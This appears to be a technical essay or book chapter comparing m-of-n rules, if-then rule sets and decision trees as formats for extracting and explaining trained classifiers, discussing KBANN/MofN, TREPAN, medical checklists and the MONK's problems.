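Two conditions from the heavier group give 10.2, which is enough. One from that group needs two from the lighter group, since 5.1 + 3.5 is only 8.6 but 5.1 + 7 is 12.1. With none from the heavier group, all three of the lighter ones are necessary and give 10.5. The weighted rule therefore becomes three rules:

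- If at least 2 of (B, C, D, E), then A.
- If at least 1 of (B, C, D, E) and at least 2 of (X, Y, Z), then A.
- If X, Y and Z, then A.

These rules are exact and require only counting, but they don't show how close some of the sums are to the threshold. If the threshold were 10.3, two conditions from the heavier group would no longer be enough.

MofN leaves a weighted rule as it is when removing the weights would take more than five rules, which happened often. In the printed rules for one of the two problems below, five of the eight rules that refer directly to the inputs still have weights. Baffes and Mooney (1993), in *Symbolic Revision of Theories with M-of-N Rules*, point out that such rules are not strictly m-of-n. They are oblique rules with only a few different weights, so the results for MofN do not test the m-of-n format alone.

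### Promoters and splice junctions

Towell and Shavlik tested both algorithms on two problems from molecular biology. One was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where the protein RNA polymerase binds to start the expression of a gene. The data contain 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 nucleotides long. (A nucleotide is one of the four "letters" of DNA, A, C, G or T.) The experts' rules require particular nucleotides in two contact regions, about 10 and 35 positions before the start of the gene, and a pattern called a conformation. These rules recognise none of the promoters, so their accuracy is 50%.

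Splice junctions are the points where a cell cuts unneeded sections out of a gene's sequence before making a protein. The task is to decide whether the middle of a 60-nucleotide sequence is the start of an unneeded section, the end of one, or neither. Towell and Shavlik used 1,000 of the 3,190 examples. The experts' 21 rules classified 61% of them correctly.

Towell and Shavlik measured accuracy with tenfold cross-validation, repeated ten times. Each time, they divided the examples into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the remaining one, until each part had served as the test set. On promoters, the MofN rules were significantly more accurate than the SUBSET rules and those of three symbolic learning methods, and about as accurate as the networks. On splice junctions, the MofN rules were again about as accurate as the networks and much more accurate than the SUBSET rules. But C4.5,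 which learns decision trees and turns them into ordinary if-then rules, did as well as MofN.

The fidelity results, which come from the training examples, were:

| Problem and method | Overall agreement | When the network is right | When the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters, MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Promoters, SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Splice junctions, MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |
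| Splice junctions, SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |

The overall figures are high mainly because the networks were usually right about the examples they had learned from. When a network was wrong, the rules usually gave a different answer. With only two classes, rules that disagree with a wrong network must be correct, so the MofN rules for promoters corrected about nine in ten of the network's mistakes, which makes them poor guides to where it fails. The rates for wrong answers are probably based on few cases. The promoter figures for MofN are also slightly inconsistent, since 99% can't be an average of 98% and 10%, although rounding or averaging over runs may explain this.

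The similar error rates on the test sets don't show that the rules also agree with the networks there, since the two may misclassify different inputs.

In earlier tests, the promoter rules were more accurate than the networks on new examples. Towell and Shavlik think that extraction made the rules more general by removing links that had fitted chance patterns in the training data. When they changed the training procedure to reduce overfitting, the networks improved, the rules stayed about the same, and the advantage disappeared.

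SUBSET extracted far more rules than MofN. It produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters, and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. MofN produced fewer rules than the experts' initial set and about as many conditions, although Towell and Shavlik counted the MofN rules and conditions before the last step, which can add rules. They admit that the MofN rules for promoters are "somewhat murky" and that a single SUBSET rule is often easier to understand than a single MofN rule. They still prefer the MofN sets because there are far fewer rules to read.

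The promoter rules also contained some biological information. The trained network did not use the conformation pattern, and other methods for revising the experts' rules dropped it too. The extracted rules kept most of the nucleotides that the experts had listed in the contact regions, but no longer required all of them to be present.

### Does each problem have a natural format?

Every rule that MofN produces can be rewritten as a set of if-then rules, though often a very long one. Towell and Shavlik therefore reject the explanation that the MofN rules have an advantage on promoters because their format is more expressive. They suggest two other reasons. First, a network can adjust rules in small steps, while symbolic methods have to add or delete whole conditions. Second, the format may suit the biology, because several hydrogen bonds can form between the DNA and the protein, and the promoter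 works if enough of them do. More generally, they propose that each problem may have a "natural" language in which its solution is shortest, and that a learning method does best when its own language is similar.

They are right about expressivity, but a long equivalent set of rules is hard to learn from about 95 training examples. Baffes and Mooney explain that EITHER, one of the symbolic methods in the comparison, had to build a separate rule for each combination of bonds by deleting different conditions from the experts' rules. Few examples can support each rule. A succinct format can therefore help a learning algorithm even when another format can express the same function.

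We can separate the two remaining explanations by using m-of-n rules without a network. Ortega, in *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory*, did this with almost no changes to the experts' rules. He dropped the conformation pattern and allowed the same number of mismatches in each of the eight rules for the contact regions. With two mismatches allowed, for example, a rule that had required six nucleotides required any four of them. The results on all 106 sequences were:

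| Mismatches allowed | Correct | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 0 | 49 |
| 1 | 78 | 0 | 28 |
| 2 | 99 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 90 | 16 | 0 |
| 4 | 62 | 44 | 0 |

Allowing two mismatches gives an accuracy of 93.4%, about the same as the best learning systems of the time. The comparison isn't fair, because Ortega chose the number of mismatches using the same sequences he measured accuracy on. He therefore also ran a version that chose the number from training examples alone, which averaged 88.7% on new sequences after 10 training examples and 92.5% after 85. Learning this one number was enough to turn rules that recognised no promoters into a good classifier.

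Ortega also tried all 388,800 ways of choosing a separate m for each of the eight rules. The best twelve classified 103 of the 106 sequences correctly, and the average accuracy across all the choices was 76.5%. The experts had evidently listed useful nucleotides but erred mainly in requiring all of them at once.

Baffes and Mooney provide a more controlled comparison. Their program, NEITHER, repairs if-then rules without a network. They ran one version that could only add or delete rules and conditions, and another that could also raise or lower m. Over 25 random splits of the promoter data, the version with m-of-n rules was significantly more accurate and produced smaller rule sets. Its accuracy was about the same as that published for KBANN, although the KBANN results came from different splits.

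This is good evidence that the small steps of network training were not essential. Donoho and Rendell draw the same conclusion in *Rerepresenting and Restructuring Domain Theories* and suggest that KBANN's power may come from its change of representation. They note that KBANN can give more predictive nucleotides heavier weights, whereas NEITHER has to count all nucleotides equally. On promoters, this seems to have made little difference to accuracy.

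Unequal weights still matter for explaining the network. One of the rules extracted for the region 35 positions before the gene has four groups of nucleotides, with weights of 5.1, 3.1, −1.9 and −3.1. An equal-weight rule could classify promoters just as well but misdescribe how the network classifies them. The best format for solving a problem may therefore differ from the best format for explaining a model trained on it.

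The promoter problem was also an unusually easy test for m-of-n rules. Koppel, Feldman and Segre (1994), in *Bias-Driven Revision of Logical Domain Theories*, call the experts' rules atypical because they are too strict but never too lenient, an error that lowering m corrects.

Results on other problems are less favourable. On splice junctions, another DNA sequence problem, C4.5 matched MofN with ordinary if-then rules. This may be because C4.5 had about 900 training examples instead of 95, enough to learn a longer set of rules.

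Baffes and Mooney's longer article, *Extending Theory Refinement to M-of-N Rules* (1993), adds a test on the diagnosis of shock, a dangerous failure of blood circulation. The correct rules include one that requires at least three of six signs, such as a rising pulse and falling blood pressure. Baffes and Mooney damaged the rules at random and had NEITHER repair them using 100 examples. With about 10% of the conditions altered, accuracy rose from 68% to 100%. With 30% altered, it rose from 44% to 94%. The version that couldn't change m did about equally well, perhaps because wrong values of m were only one of five kinds of damage.

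### Checklists learned from data

Medicine already uses m-of-n rules as checklists, which flag a patient when enough boxes are ticked. Panels of experts write many of them. In *Learning Optimal Predictive Checklists*, Zhang, Ustun and colleagues (2021) instead learn the list from patient records by integer programming, a method for finding the best solution when some quantities must be whole numbers. Their program selects the items and the value of m to misclassify as few patients as possible. Among equally accurate lists, it chooses the shortest. If several are equally short, it chooses the one with the smallest m, because a user can stop as soon as m boxes are ticked. It can also choose one cut-off for a numerical feature from several candidates.

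Zhang and colleagues tested lists of up to eight items on seven clinical tasks, with the data balanced so that guessing would give an error of 50%. They compared lists where one tick is enough, lists where the program chooses m, and two more flexible models. Logistic regression gives each item its own weight, and XGBoost combines many decision trees. The average errors on new patients were:

| Task | One tick is enough | Program chooses m | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
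|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 5.2% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Death after cardiogenic shock | 29.2% | 22.6% | 21.6% | 26.3% |
| Death after kidney failure | 34.7% | 33.8% | 30.9% | 25.3% |
| Death in hospital | 37.8% | 29.2% | 25.0% | 28.0% |
| PTSD | 16.2% | 8.7% | 8.0% | 4.6% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 35.2% | 33.9% | 33.0% | 36.6% |
| Heart disease | 29.1% | 16.7% | 17.6% | 17.6% |

Choosing m reduced the error on every task compared with an "or", but this doesn't show that a checklist would beat a full set of if-then rules. Logistic regression was clearly better than the checklist at predicting deaths in hospital, and XGBoost was clearly better at predicting deaths after kidney failure. These models could use every available item, so their advantage may come from the extra items as well as from unequal weights.

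The readmission checklist predicts that a patient will return to hospital within 30 days if at least three of these items apply:

- at least one admission in the past year
- at least 14 bed days
- a stay of at least 8 days
- chronic or uncontrolled pain
- mood problems in the past five years
- substance abuse in the past month

A patient with a long stay may well meet both the bed-days item and the length-of-stay item. Time in hospital then counts almost double, even though every item formally has the same weight.

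The method also calculates a lower limit for the training error of any permitted checklist. If a list reaches that limit, no other permitted list could do better, so a disappointing result must come from the format or the available items. The heart disease list had a training error of 13.6%, but the limit was 6.2%, so a much better list might exist. When the program could choose both m and the cut-offs, it proved its list optimal within the one-hour time limit on only one of the seven tasks, ADHD.

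One of the tasks closely resembles rule extraction. The PCL-5 is a questionnaire for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) with 20 questions and a fixed scoring rule that counts symptoms in four clusters. Zhang and colleagues looked for a shorter checklist that reproduces its answers. Their checklist has eight items and predicts PTSD if at least four apply. It agreed with the questionnaire on 94.1% of training patients and 90.9% of new patients, whereas the promoter results include no test of fidelity on new cases. But the checklist pools items from different clusters, so a patient can meet the threshold of four items without having symptoms in every cluster.

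Zhang and colleagues also found that a checklist for predicting death after kidney failure had false alarm rates that differed by 54.5 percentage points between Black women and white men when tested on new patients. Limiting such differences during training reduced the gap to 30.6 points, while the overall false alarm rate rose from 52.6% to 55.0%. The researchers warn against treating checklist items as causes and against choosing checklists only because they look interpretable.

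An older method, unit weighting, extracts a checklist from a trained model. *Learning Predictive Checklists with Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2024) describes a version that starts with logistic regression. It turns each numerical feature into a yes-or-no item using the average as a cut-off, reverses the items with negative weights, and tries different values of m. This is similar to running MofN with a single group of links. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, learning the checklist directly gave a lower error on new patients than unit weighting did in five of the seven tasks.

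*Learning predictive checklists from continuous medical data* (2022) describes a method that learns the items themselves, along with m and which items to include. The 2024 paper notes that earlier checklist methods can't use time series directly, so its comparisons give them only the average of each measurement. A checklist that uses only averages would treat a patient whose blood pressure is rising the same as one whose blood pressure is falling if their averages were equal.

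## What does a decision tree add to a set of rules?

A decision tree gives every input exactly one class, whereas a set of if-then or m-of-n rules can leave some inputs without a class and give others two. Each input follows a single path from the first test, called the root, to a leaf, and *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) includes this unique path in its formal definition of a tree. Every test has a branch for each possible result, so every input reaches a leaf. Any two paths separate at some test, where one requires a condition and the other requires its negation, so no input can satisfy both. Siala and colleagues need a satisfiability solver to search a rule set for gaps and conflicts, which a tree cannot have.

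Full coverage also makes extraction easier. Some algorithms build a rule set by generalising from one example after another. Craven (1996) points out in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* that as the rules accumulate, it gets harder to find the regions that none of them covers. His earlier algorithm, which extracted if-then rules, had this problem, so he switched to trees. A tree covers every input from the start, because a single leaf that predicts the most common class is already a complete classifier, and each new test only divides one region into smaller ones. The algorithm can then concentrate on the regions where the tree often disagrees with the model.

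Coverage doesn't mean that every leaf is reliable. The algorithm has to put a class on each one, even where the model's answers are mixed. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for reasoning about decision trees, therefore attaches a fidelity to each leaf of an extracted tree: the estimated probability that the model gives the same class as the leaf. Because the leaves don't overlap, their fidelities combine into the fidelity of the whole tree. Suppose 50%, 30% and 20% of inputs reach three leaves, with fidelities of 99%, 95% and 70%. The overall fidelity is then

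0.5 × 99% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 92%.

The third leaf accounts for six of the eight points of disagreement, so a reader knows which part of the tree to distrust. This calculation doesn't work for overlapping rules, because some inputs would be counted more than once.

### From a tree to rules and back

To turn a tree into a rule set, we write one rule for each path that ends in the class. The tree for the fever, cough and fatigue example gives:

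- If fever and cough, then diagnosis.
- If fever, no cough and fatigue, then diagnosis.
- If no fever, cough and fatigue, then diagnosis.

The original rule set had six conditions and this one has eight. The extra conditions, "no cough" and "no fever", stop the rules from overlapping. A patient with all three symptoms satisfies all three of the original rules but only one of the new rules. Neither absence is evidence for the diagnosis, although someone who reads a path as a list of reasons might think it is.

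The other three paths give rules for "no diagnosis", such as "if no fever and no cough, then no diagnosis". A tree therefore contains two DNFs, one for each class. It states the conditions for a negative answer, whereas a one-class rule set covers all negative cases with an "otherwise".

Converting rules into a tree is harder than the reverse. Every path in a tree begins at the root, so every rule taken from the tree has a condition on the feature tested there. The chronic kidney disease rules have no feature in common. A tree could test for diabetes first and classify diabetic patients immediately, but all its other paths would then include "no diabetes".

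A tree can also contain only a few short rules. With yes-or-no features, a path with two tests covers a quarter of all possible combinations. Since paths don't overlap, a tree can have at most four paths of that length, counting both classes. A rule set can have any number of rules with two conditions, because its rules can overlap.

Chiu (2025), in *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects*, compares the two formats as ways to describe who should receive a treatment. He notes that a tree whose longest path has L tests converts into at most 2^(L−1) rules, each with at most L conditions, but that the reverse doesn't hold. The following policy has the same structure as his example:

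- If adult, no allergy and fever, then drug.
- If adult, no allergy and pain, then drug.

Each rule has three conditions, but any tree for this policy has a path with four tests. One such path is for an adult without an allergy who has only one of the two symptoms, the one that the tree tests later. After the test for the other symptom, the drug still depends on the remaining three features.

Chiu concludes that rule sets are the better choice when an analyst has to limit complexity. A limit of three tests per path excludes the simple drug policy. A limit of four admits it, but also admits trees with 16 leaves, which can correspond to eight rules with four conditions each. This is a good argument against limiting a tree's depth, but a weaker argument against using trees at all. The policy fits into a tree with four tests and five leaves, so a limit on the total number of tests would allow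 it and still exclude the large trees. Chiu also overstates how much the tree has to change. He writes that it must begin with a feature that the two rules don't share, but testing age, allergy, fever and pain in that order works. Finally, his task is to describe only the people to treat, so the conditions a tree states for everyone else are an advantage only if the reader also wants to know about those people.

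### The replication problem

The drug policy costs the tree one extra test. Rules that have no conditions in common can cost far more. Suppose a clinic refers patients who have a fever and a cough, and also patients who have a rash and a headache. The rule set has two rules with two conditions each. A tree for the same policy is:

```
fever?
├─ yes → cough?
│        ├─ yes → REFER
│        └─ no  → rash?
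│                 ├─ yes → headache?
│                 │        ├─ yes → REFER
│                 │        └─ no  → none
│                 └─ no  → none
└─ no  → rash?
         ├─ yes → headache?
         │        ├─ yes → REFER
         │        └─ no  → none
         └─ no  → none
```

The tests for rash and headache appear twice in the tree. A patient can fail "fever and cough" by having no fever or by having a fever without a cough, and the tree sends these patients down different branches. In a decision list, everyone who fails the first rule goes on to the second, whichever condition they failed. Branches of a tree never rejoin, so the tree needs a separate copy of the remaining tests for each kind of failure. Pagallo, in *Learning DNF by Decision Trees*, calls this the replication problem.

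Changing the order of the tests doesn't remove it. The four patients who have exactly one symptom from each pair, such as fever and rash, get no referral. If the patient with fever and rash shared a leaf with the patient with cough and rash, the path to that leaf could test neither fever nor cough, because the two patients differ on both. A patient with fever, cough and rash would then reach the same leaf and wrongly get no referral. The same argument applies to any two of the four patients, so the tree needs at least four "none" leaves. Each further pair of symptoms in the policy doubles that minimum but adds only one rule to the rule set.

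Pagallo's remedy is to let a test combine several features. If "fever and cough" is one test and "rash and headache" is another, the referral tree has two tests and three leaves. The learning algorithm has to discover which combinations are useful, and *Boolean Feature Discovery in Empirical Learning* (Pagallo and Haussler, 1990) presents two methods that add them while the tree grows. Both outperformed a standard tree learner on randomly generated functions with short DNFs. Every function had a compact rule set by construction, so the results show that the remedy works when such a rule set exists, but not how often real classifiers have one. Combined tests also move some of the complexity from the branches into the nodes, so counting nodes understates the tree's complexity.

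### How TREPAN extracts a tree

TREPAN is an extraction algorithm that uses m-of-n conditions as its combined tests. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik treat extraction as an ordinary learning problem, with the great advantage that the learner can query the correct answer for any input. They call the network an oracle because its output counts as the correct answer. TREPAN doesn't use the network's weights, so it works equally well on other kinds of model.

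The algorithm begins by replacing the true classes of the training examples with the network's answers. It then starts with a single leaf and repeatedly chooses one leaf to expand, using the score

reach × (1 − fidelity).

Reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf, so the score is the share of all inputs that arrive there and on which the tree and the network disagree. In the example with three leaves, the scores are 0.005, 0.015 and 0.06, so TREPAN would expand the third leaf. Craven and Shavlik call this best-first expansion. Most tree learners complete one branch before they start the next, so stopping them early would leave a lopsided tree. TREPAN can stop after any number of tests and will have worked on the largest known errors first.

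An ordinary tree learner has fewer examples for choosing each test as the tree gets deeper. If it starts with 273 patients and each test divides them evenly, only about 17 reach each branch after four tests. TREPAN generates additional inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path and has the network classify them, until it has at least 1,000 examples for choosing the next test. It draws each feature's value from that feature's distribution in the training data. This keeps individual values realistic but largely ignores how features depend on each other, so some generated inputs may combine values that never occur together.

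TREPAN then finds the best test on a single feature and tries to improve it by adding conditions. It can add a condition and keep m the same, or add a condition and raise m by one. In Craven's version of the algorithm, the measure of improvement is information gain, which is the reduction in uncertainty about the class. The diagnosis example shows how the search proceeds if all eight combinations of symptoms are equally common:

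1. The test "fever" has a gain of 0.19 bits.
2. Adding cough and keeping m at 1 gives "at least 1 of (fever, cough)", with a gain of 0.31 bits.
3. Adding fatigue and raising m to 2 gives "at least 2 of (fever, cough, fatigue)". The gain is 1 bit, the maximum, because this test settles the class completely.

Craven's version keeps the two best candidates at each step, because a search that follows only the best one can miss a better test that grows out of a weaker candidate. It rejects conditions that make no statistically significant difference to how the test divides the examples, and removes those that turn out to be unnecessary. No feature may appear in more than one m-of-n test on the same path. Without this restriction, generating an input that satisfies every test on a path could become a hard logic problem, and a reader trying to work out which inputs follow that path would face much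 the same problem.

A leaf becomes final when TREPAN is confident that nearly all the inputs that reach it get the same class from the network. The exact requirement is that the probability of the share being below 1 − ε must be less than δ. If every input seen so far has the same class, Craven's formula for the number of inputs required is

z²(1 − ε)/ε,

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ. Craven and Shavlik set both ε and δ to 0.05, which makes z about 1.645 and the number 52. Such a leaf may still be wrong about as many as one input in 20. Thrun's validity interval analysis can prove that a rule holds everywhere in a region, whereas TREPAN provides only a statistical assurance, and only for inputs like those it generates.

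The user also sets a maximum number of tests. When the tree is finished, TREPAN merges any subtree whose leaves all have the same class into a single leaf.

### Results on four data sets

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with two algorithms that learn trees directly from the training data. C4.5 uses tests on single features, and ID2-of-3 uses m-of-n tests. The four tasks were to diagnose heart disease in 303 patients, recognise promoters among 468 DNA sequences, recognise the parts of DNA that code for proteins in 20,000 examples, and predict the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes. The results on test examples were:

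| Data set | TREPAN fidelity | TREPAN accuracy | Network accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | C4.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 81.8% | 84.5% | 74.6% | 71.0% |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 87.6% | 90.6% | 83.5% | 84.4% |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 91.4% | 94.1% | 90.9% | 90.3% |
| Voting | 95.9% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 87.8% | 89.2% |

The extracted trees were less accurate than the networks but more accurate than the trees learned from the data. Their advantage over both tree learners was statistically significant on every data set except promoters. The comparison favours extraction to some extent, because Craven chose problems on which networks do better than tree learners. On other problems there would be less reason to train a network.

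We can also work out how often each tree repeats the network's mistakes. With two classes, whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. On promoters they disagree on 14.3% of sequences, and the network is 3 percentage points more accurate. The tree must therefore be right and the network wrong on about 5.7% of sequences. The network is wrong on 9.4% in total, so the tree repeats only about 40% of its mistakes. The same calculation gives 58% for protein coding, 83% for voting and 90% for heart disease. The heart disease tree is therefore a good guide to where its network fails, while the promoter tree is a poor one even though its accuracy is close to its network's.

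The table below gives the size of each tree in tests and in conditions. A test on a single feature counts as one condition, and an m-of-n test counts as n. C4.5 tests one feature at a time, so its trees have as many conditions as tests, and one column gives both.

| Data set | TREPAN tests | TREPAN conditions | ID2-of-3 tests | ID2-of-3 conditions | C4.5 tests and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
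| Heart disease | 11.8 | 20.8 | 15.7 | 48.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 9.2 | 23.8 | 12.6 | 47.5 | 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 10.0 | 36.0 | 66.0 | 455.3 | 155.0 |
| Voting | 11.2 | 20.8 | 19.2 | 77.3 | 20.1 |

The difference is greatest for protein coding, where C4.5 needs 155 tests and TREPAN 10. Counting conditions instead of tests reduces the ratio from more than 15 to about 4. On the other three data sets, TREPAN's trees have fewer tests than C4.5's but more conditions, sometimes slightly and sometimes considerably. Craven and Shavlik argue from these figures that the extracted trees are as comprehensible as ordinary ones, but they didn't test this with readers.

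Two further applications in Craven's thesis show where a tree and a network tend to disagree. One network controlled a lift in a simulated ten-storey building by estimating the value of stopping and of continuing. TREPAN extracted a tree from it with four tests and 14 conditions. The tree chose the same action about 90% of the time, even in traffic patterns absent from the data used to extract it. Most disagreements occurred where the network gave the two actions almost the same value. Another network predicted whether the dollar would rise or fall against the German mark. The extracted tree had a fidelity of only about 80%, but trading on its predictions produced gains and losses close to those of the network. Craven attributes this to the tree matching the network's strong predictions and missing many of those near zero. Fidelity counts all disagreements equally, so a tree that disagreed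 just as often, but on the clearest cases, would have the same fidelity.

### Format or method?

These results don't show that trees with m-of-n tests are a better format than ordinary trees, because TREPAN and C4.5 differ in more than their tests. TREPAN also learns from the network's answers, can generate any number of examples, and stops at 15 tests. C4.5 had no such limit and grew a tree with 155 tests for protein coding. The results don't measure how well it would have done with ten.

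ID2-of-3 is a better comparison because it learns from the same data as C4.5 and differs mainly in using m-of-n tests. These tests did not consistently improve accuracy. ID2-of-3 was more accurate than C4.5 on heart disease and protein coding but less accurate on promoters and voting. Its trees were also longer to read, with about three to four times as many conditions on all four data sets.

Some of that length came from the way ID2-of-3 searches for tests. Craven added TREPAN's safeguards against unnecessary conditions and ran it again on six data sets: the original four, one on the pronunciation of English words and one on faults in telephone lines. The improved version was more accurate than C4.5 on four of the six, this time including the voting data set, but it still used more conditions than C4.5 on all six.

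Craven also removed parts of TREPAN one at a time and measured fidelity as the trees grew to 31 tests. This separates the format from the method more directly:

- With single-feature tests only, fidelity was lower on most data sets for the same number of tests. On promoters, a tree with one m-of-n test had a higher fidelity than much larger trees with ordinary tests.
- Without generated inputs, fidelity was clearly lower on heart disease, promoters and pronunciation. It was about the same on voting and on protein coding, which has plenty of training data. On the telephone data it was higher, because the features there depend on each other and the generated inputs were misleading.
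- When the tree grew one whole level at a time, fidelity hardly changed. The main benefit of best-first expansion is that the user can choose the exact size of the tree.

Both the m-of-n tests and the generated inputs therefore contribute to TREPAN's fidelity. But the experiment with single-feature tests holds the number of tests constant and lets the number of conditions vary. Craven acknowledges this, and it matters most for promoters. In his main experiments, which allowed up to 31 tests, TREPAN's promoter trees had about 12 tests with 106 conditions, while C4.5's trees had seven conditions. TREPAN's trees had higher fidelity than the smaller promoter trees in the earlier paper (89.1% compared with 85.7%), but they had more than four times as many conditions and about the same accuracy. A fair test of the format would compare trees with equal numbers of conditions.

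The size limit can also be too strict. On the pronunciation problem, the improved ID2-of-3 was significantly more accurate than TREPAN, at 85.3% against 83.9%. Its trees had 137 tests on average, compared with 26 for TREPAN. Craven attributes TREPAN's lower accuracy largely to the limit, and the fidelity of its trees on this problem was still rising as they grew.

### Tree extraction since TREPAN

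Training a tree on a model's predictions, now called a surrogate tree, is still a common way to explain the model. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) applies this method to random forests, which combine the predictions of many trees, and calls it "oracle coaching". It compares the method with choosing the most representative tree from the forest and with building a new tree to represent the forest. These alternatives are possible because the model already consists of trees, while TREPAN needs only the model's predictions.

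TREPAN chooses one test at a time and never revises an earlier choice, so it can miss a better tree of the same size. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, suggests using existing programs that search for the best possible tree under a limit on depth or size. If the model's answers replace the true classes in the training data, these programs will find the tree within that limit that has the highest fidelity on those examples. The guarantee applies only to the examples supplied, so the choice of inputs remains as important as it was for TREPAN.

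Other researchers aim for a tree that agrees with the model on every input. The survey reports that Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 how to convert any random forest or boosted ensemble of trees into a single tree of minimal size that computes the same function. Even this minimal tree can be large, since it may have to repeat the same tests on many branches. Vidal and Schiffer also proved that checking whether a given tree is equivalent to an ensemble is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) and *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) also deal with conversion rather than imitation, but for neural networks.

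Surrogate trees with ordinary tests approximate deeper networks poorly, even when they explain only one decision. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) tests this with LIME, which fits a simple model to a classifier's answers around a single input. It used five data sets and networks of increasing depth, and measured how closely the simple model reproduced the network's numerical output near that input. The fidelity of ordinary trees levelled off or fell once the networks had more than two or three layers. The fidelity of linear models fell even faster, while neural decision trees, which combine a tree with a neural network, stayed much more faithful. The paper attributes the ordinary trees' poor fidelity to their single-feature tests, which can only approximate a curved boundary in steps. An m-of-n test on thresholds has the same limitation, because each of its conditions still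 compares one feature with a constant.

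## How large does the same concept become in each format?

On numerical features, some formats cannot represent certain models exactly. Box rules, for example, cannot represent a diagonal boundary. On yes-or-no features, if-then rules, m-of-n rules and decision trees can represent the same concepts and differ only in the space they need. The table below gives the size of an exact representation of five concepts in each format. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The if-then rules describe the "yes" class, and every input that matches none of them gets "no".

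| Concept | If-then rules | M-of-n rules | Leaves in a decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of n conditions | 1 | 1 | n + 1 |
| At least k of 2k − 1 conditions | C(2k − 1, k) | 1 | C(2k, k) |
| For example, at least 5 of 9 | 126 | 1 | 252 |
| Exactly 2 of 6 conditions | 15 | 2, with "and not" between them | 41 |
| At least one of k separate pairs | k | k | at least 2ᵏ for "no" alone |
| An odd number of n conditions (n ≥ 2) | 2ⁿ⁻¹ | no single rule | 2ⁿ |

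Nearly all of these numbers follow from one observation about pivotal conditions. A condition is pivotal for an input if changing that condition alone would change the input's class. Any correct rule that covers the input must test the pivotal condition, because otherwise the rule would still apply after the change and give the wrong class. The input's path through a decision tree must test it too, because otherwise both versions of the input would reach the same leaf.

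### Conjunctions and majorities

A conjunction of n conditions is a single if-then rule, and also a single m-of-n rule with m = n. In a decision tree, the path to "yes" must test all n conditions, because the answer changes if any one of them fails. Each test also has a branch to a "no" leaf, so the tree has n + 1 leaves.

A single m-of-n rule can express a majority, meaning at least k of 2k − 1 conditions are true. If an input has exactly k true conditions, making any one of them false changes the answer to "no", so an if-then rule or "yes" path that covers this input must require all k. Any other input with exactly k true conditions lacks at least one of these, so it needs a different rule and a different leaf. A majority therefore needs C(2k − 1, k) if-then rules, and a decision tree for it needs at least as many "yes" leaves.

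The minimum number of "no" leaves follows in the same way from inputs with exactly k − 1 true conditions. Their k false conditions are all pivotal, so each of these inputs needs its own leaf. There are C(2k − 1, k − 1) such inputs, which equals the number of "yes" leaves, so the tree needs at least C(2k, k) leaves in total. Testing the conditions in a fixed order and stopping as soon as k have held or k have failed gives a tree of exactly this size.

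The 126 if-then rules for "at least 5 of 9" have five conditions each. Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025), in *Interpretable DNFs*, point out that the decision tree must also be deep. If the answers along a path alternate between yes and no, neither answer occurs five times until the ninth test.

### Exactly two of six

"Exactly two of six" is the second of three artificial tasks on which *The MONK's Problems* (Thrun, Bala and colleagues, 1991) compared some 25 learning programs. The tasks were the basis of the first international comparison of learning algorithms, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *MONK's Problems* (1992). The inputs are 432 imaginary robots, and a robot belongs to the class if it has exactly two of these six features: a round head, a round body, a red jacket, a sword in hand, a smile and a tie.

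A robot in the class would leave it if any one of the six conditions changed. Each rule must therefore test all six, and each of the C(6, 2) = 15 combinations needs its own rule. A tree needs 15 "yes" leaves for the same reason. It also needs 20 "no" leaves for the combinations with three true conditions, because making any of the three false would bring the robot into the class. It needs six more for the combinations with one true condition, because making any of the other five true would do the same. The total is at least 41 leaves, and a tree that stops at the third true condition or the fifth false one has exactly 41.

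No single m-of-n rule can express the concept, because a rule that applies still applies when more of its conditions are met. Towell and Shavlik write it with two clauses: at least 2 of the six, and not at least 3 of the six. The "and not" is essential. In a plain set, any rule that applies puts a robot in the class, so every rule must be correct on its own. If an m-of-n rule covered a robot in the class that failed one of its conditions, it would also cover an otherwise identical robot that meets that condition, which is outside the class. The only correct m-of-n rules therefore require all six conditions, and a plain set needs 15 of them, the same number as with ordinary if-then rules.

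AQ17-FCLS, one of the programs in the 1991 comparison, ran into this problem. It learns rules that apply when a certain share of their conditions hold, which makes them m-of-n rules. It described the robots outside the class with two rules, "at least three conditions hold" and "at least five fail". But it could not express "neither of these", so it produced 18 rules for the class itself, 17 of them ordinary conjunctions. Even with these rules, it recognised only 85.2% of the robots in the class.

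Most other programs did worse. Only 142 of the 432 robots belong to the class, so answering "no" every time is right for 67.1% of them. The tree learner ID3 scored 67.9%, and the rule learner CN2 scored 69.0%. Four entries classified every robot correctly. Three were neural networks, which can add up evidence. The fourth, AQ17-DCI, created a feature that counts how many of the six conditions hold, and then needed only the test "the count is 2".

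Assistant Professional, another tree learner, grew a tree with 57 leaves, 16 more than the exact tree has, but still classified only 81.25% of the robots correctly. It had 169 training examples, or about four for each leaf of the exact tree. Its developers noted that a tree has to test almost every feature to classify a robot. If all 64 combinations of conditions are equally common, the exact tree needs five tests on average.

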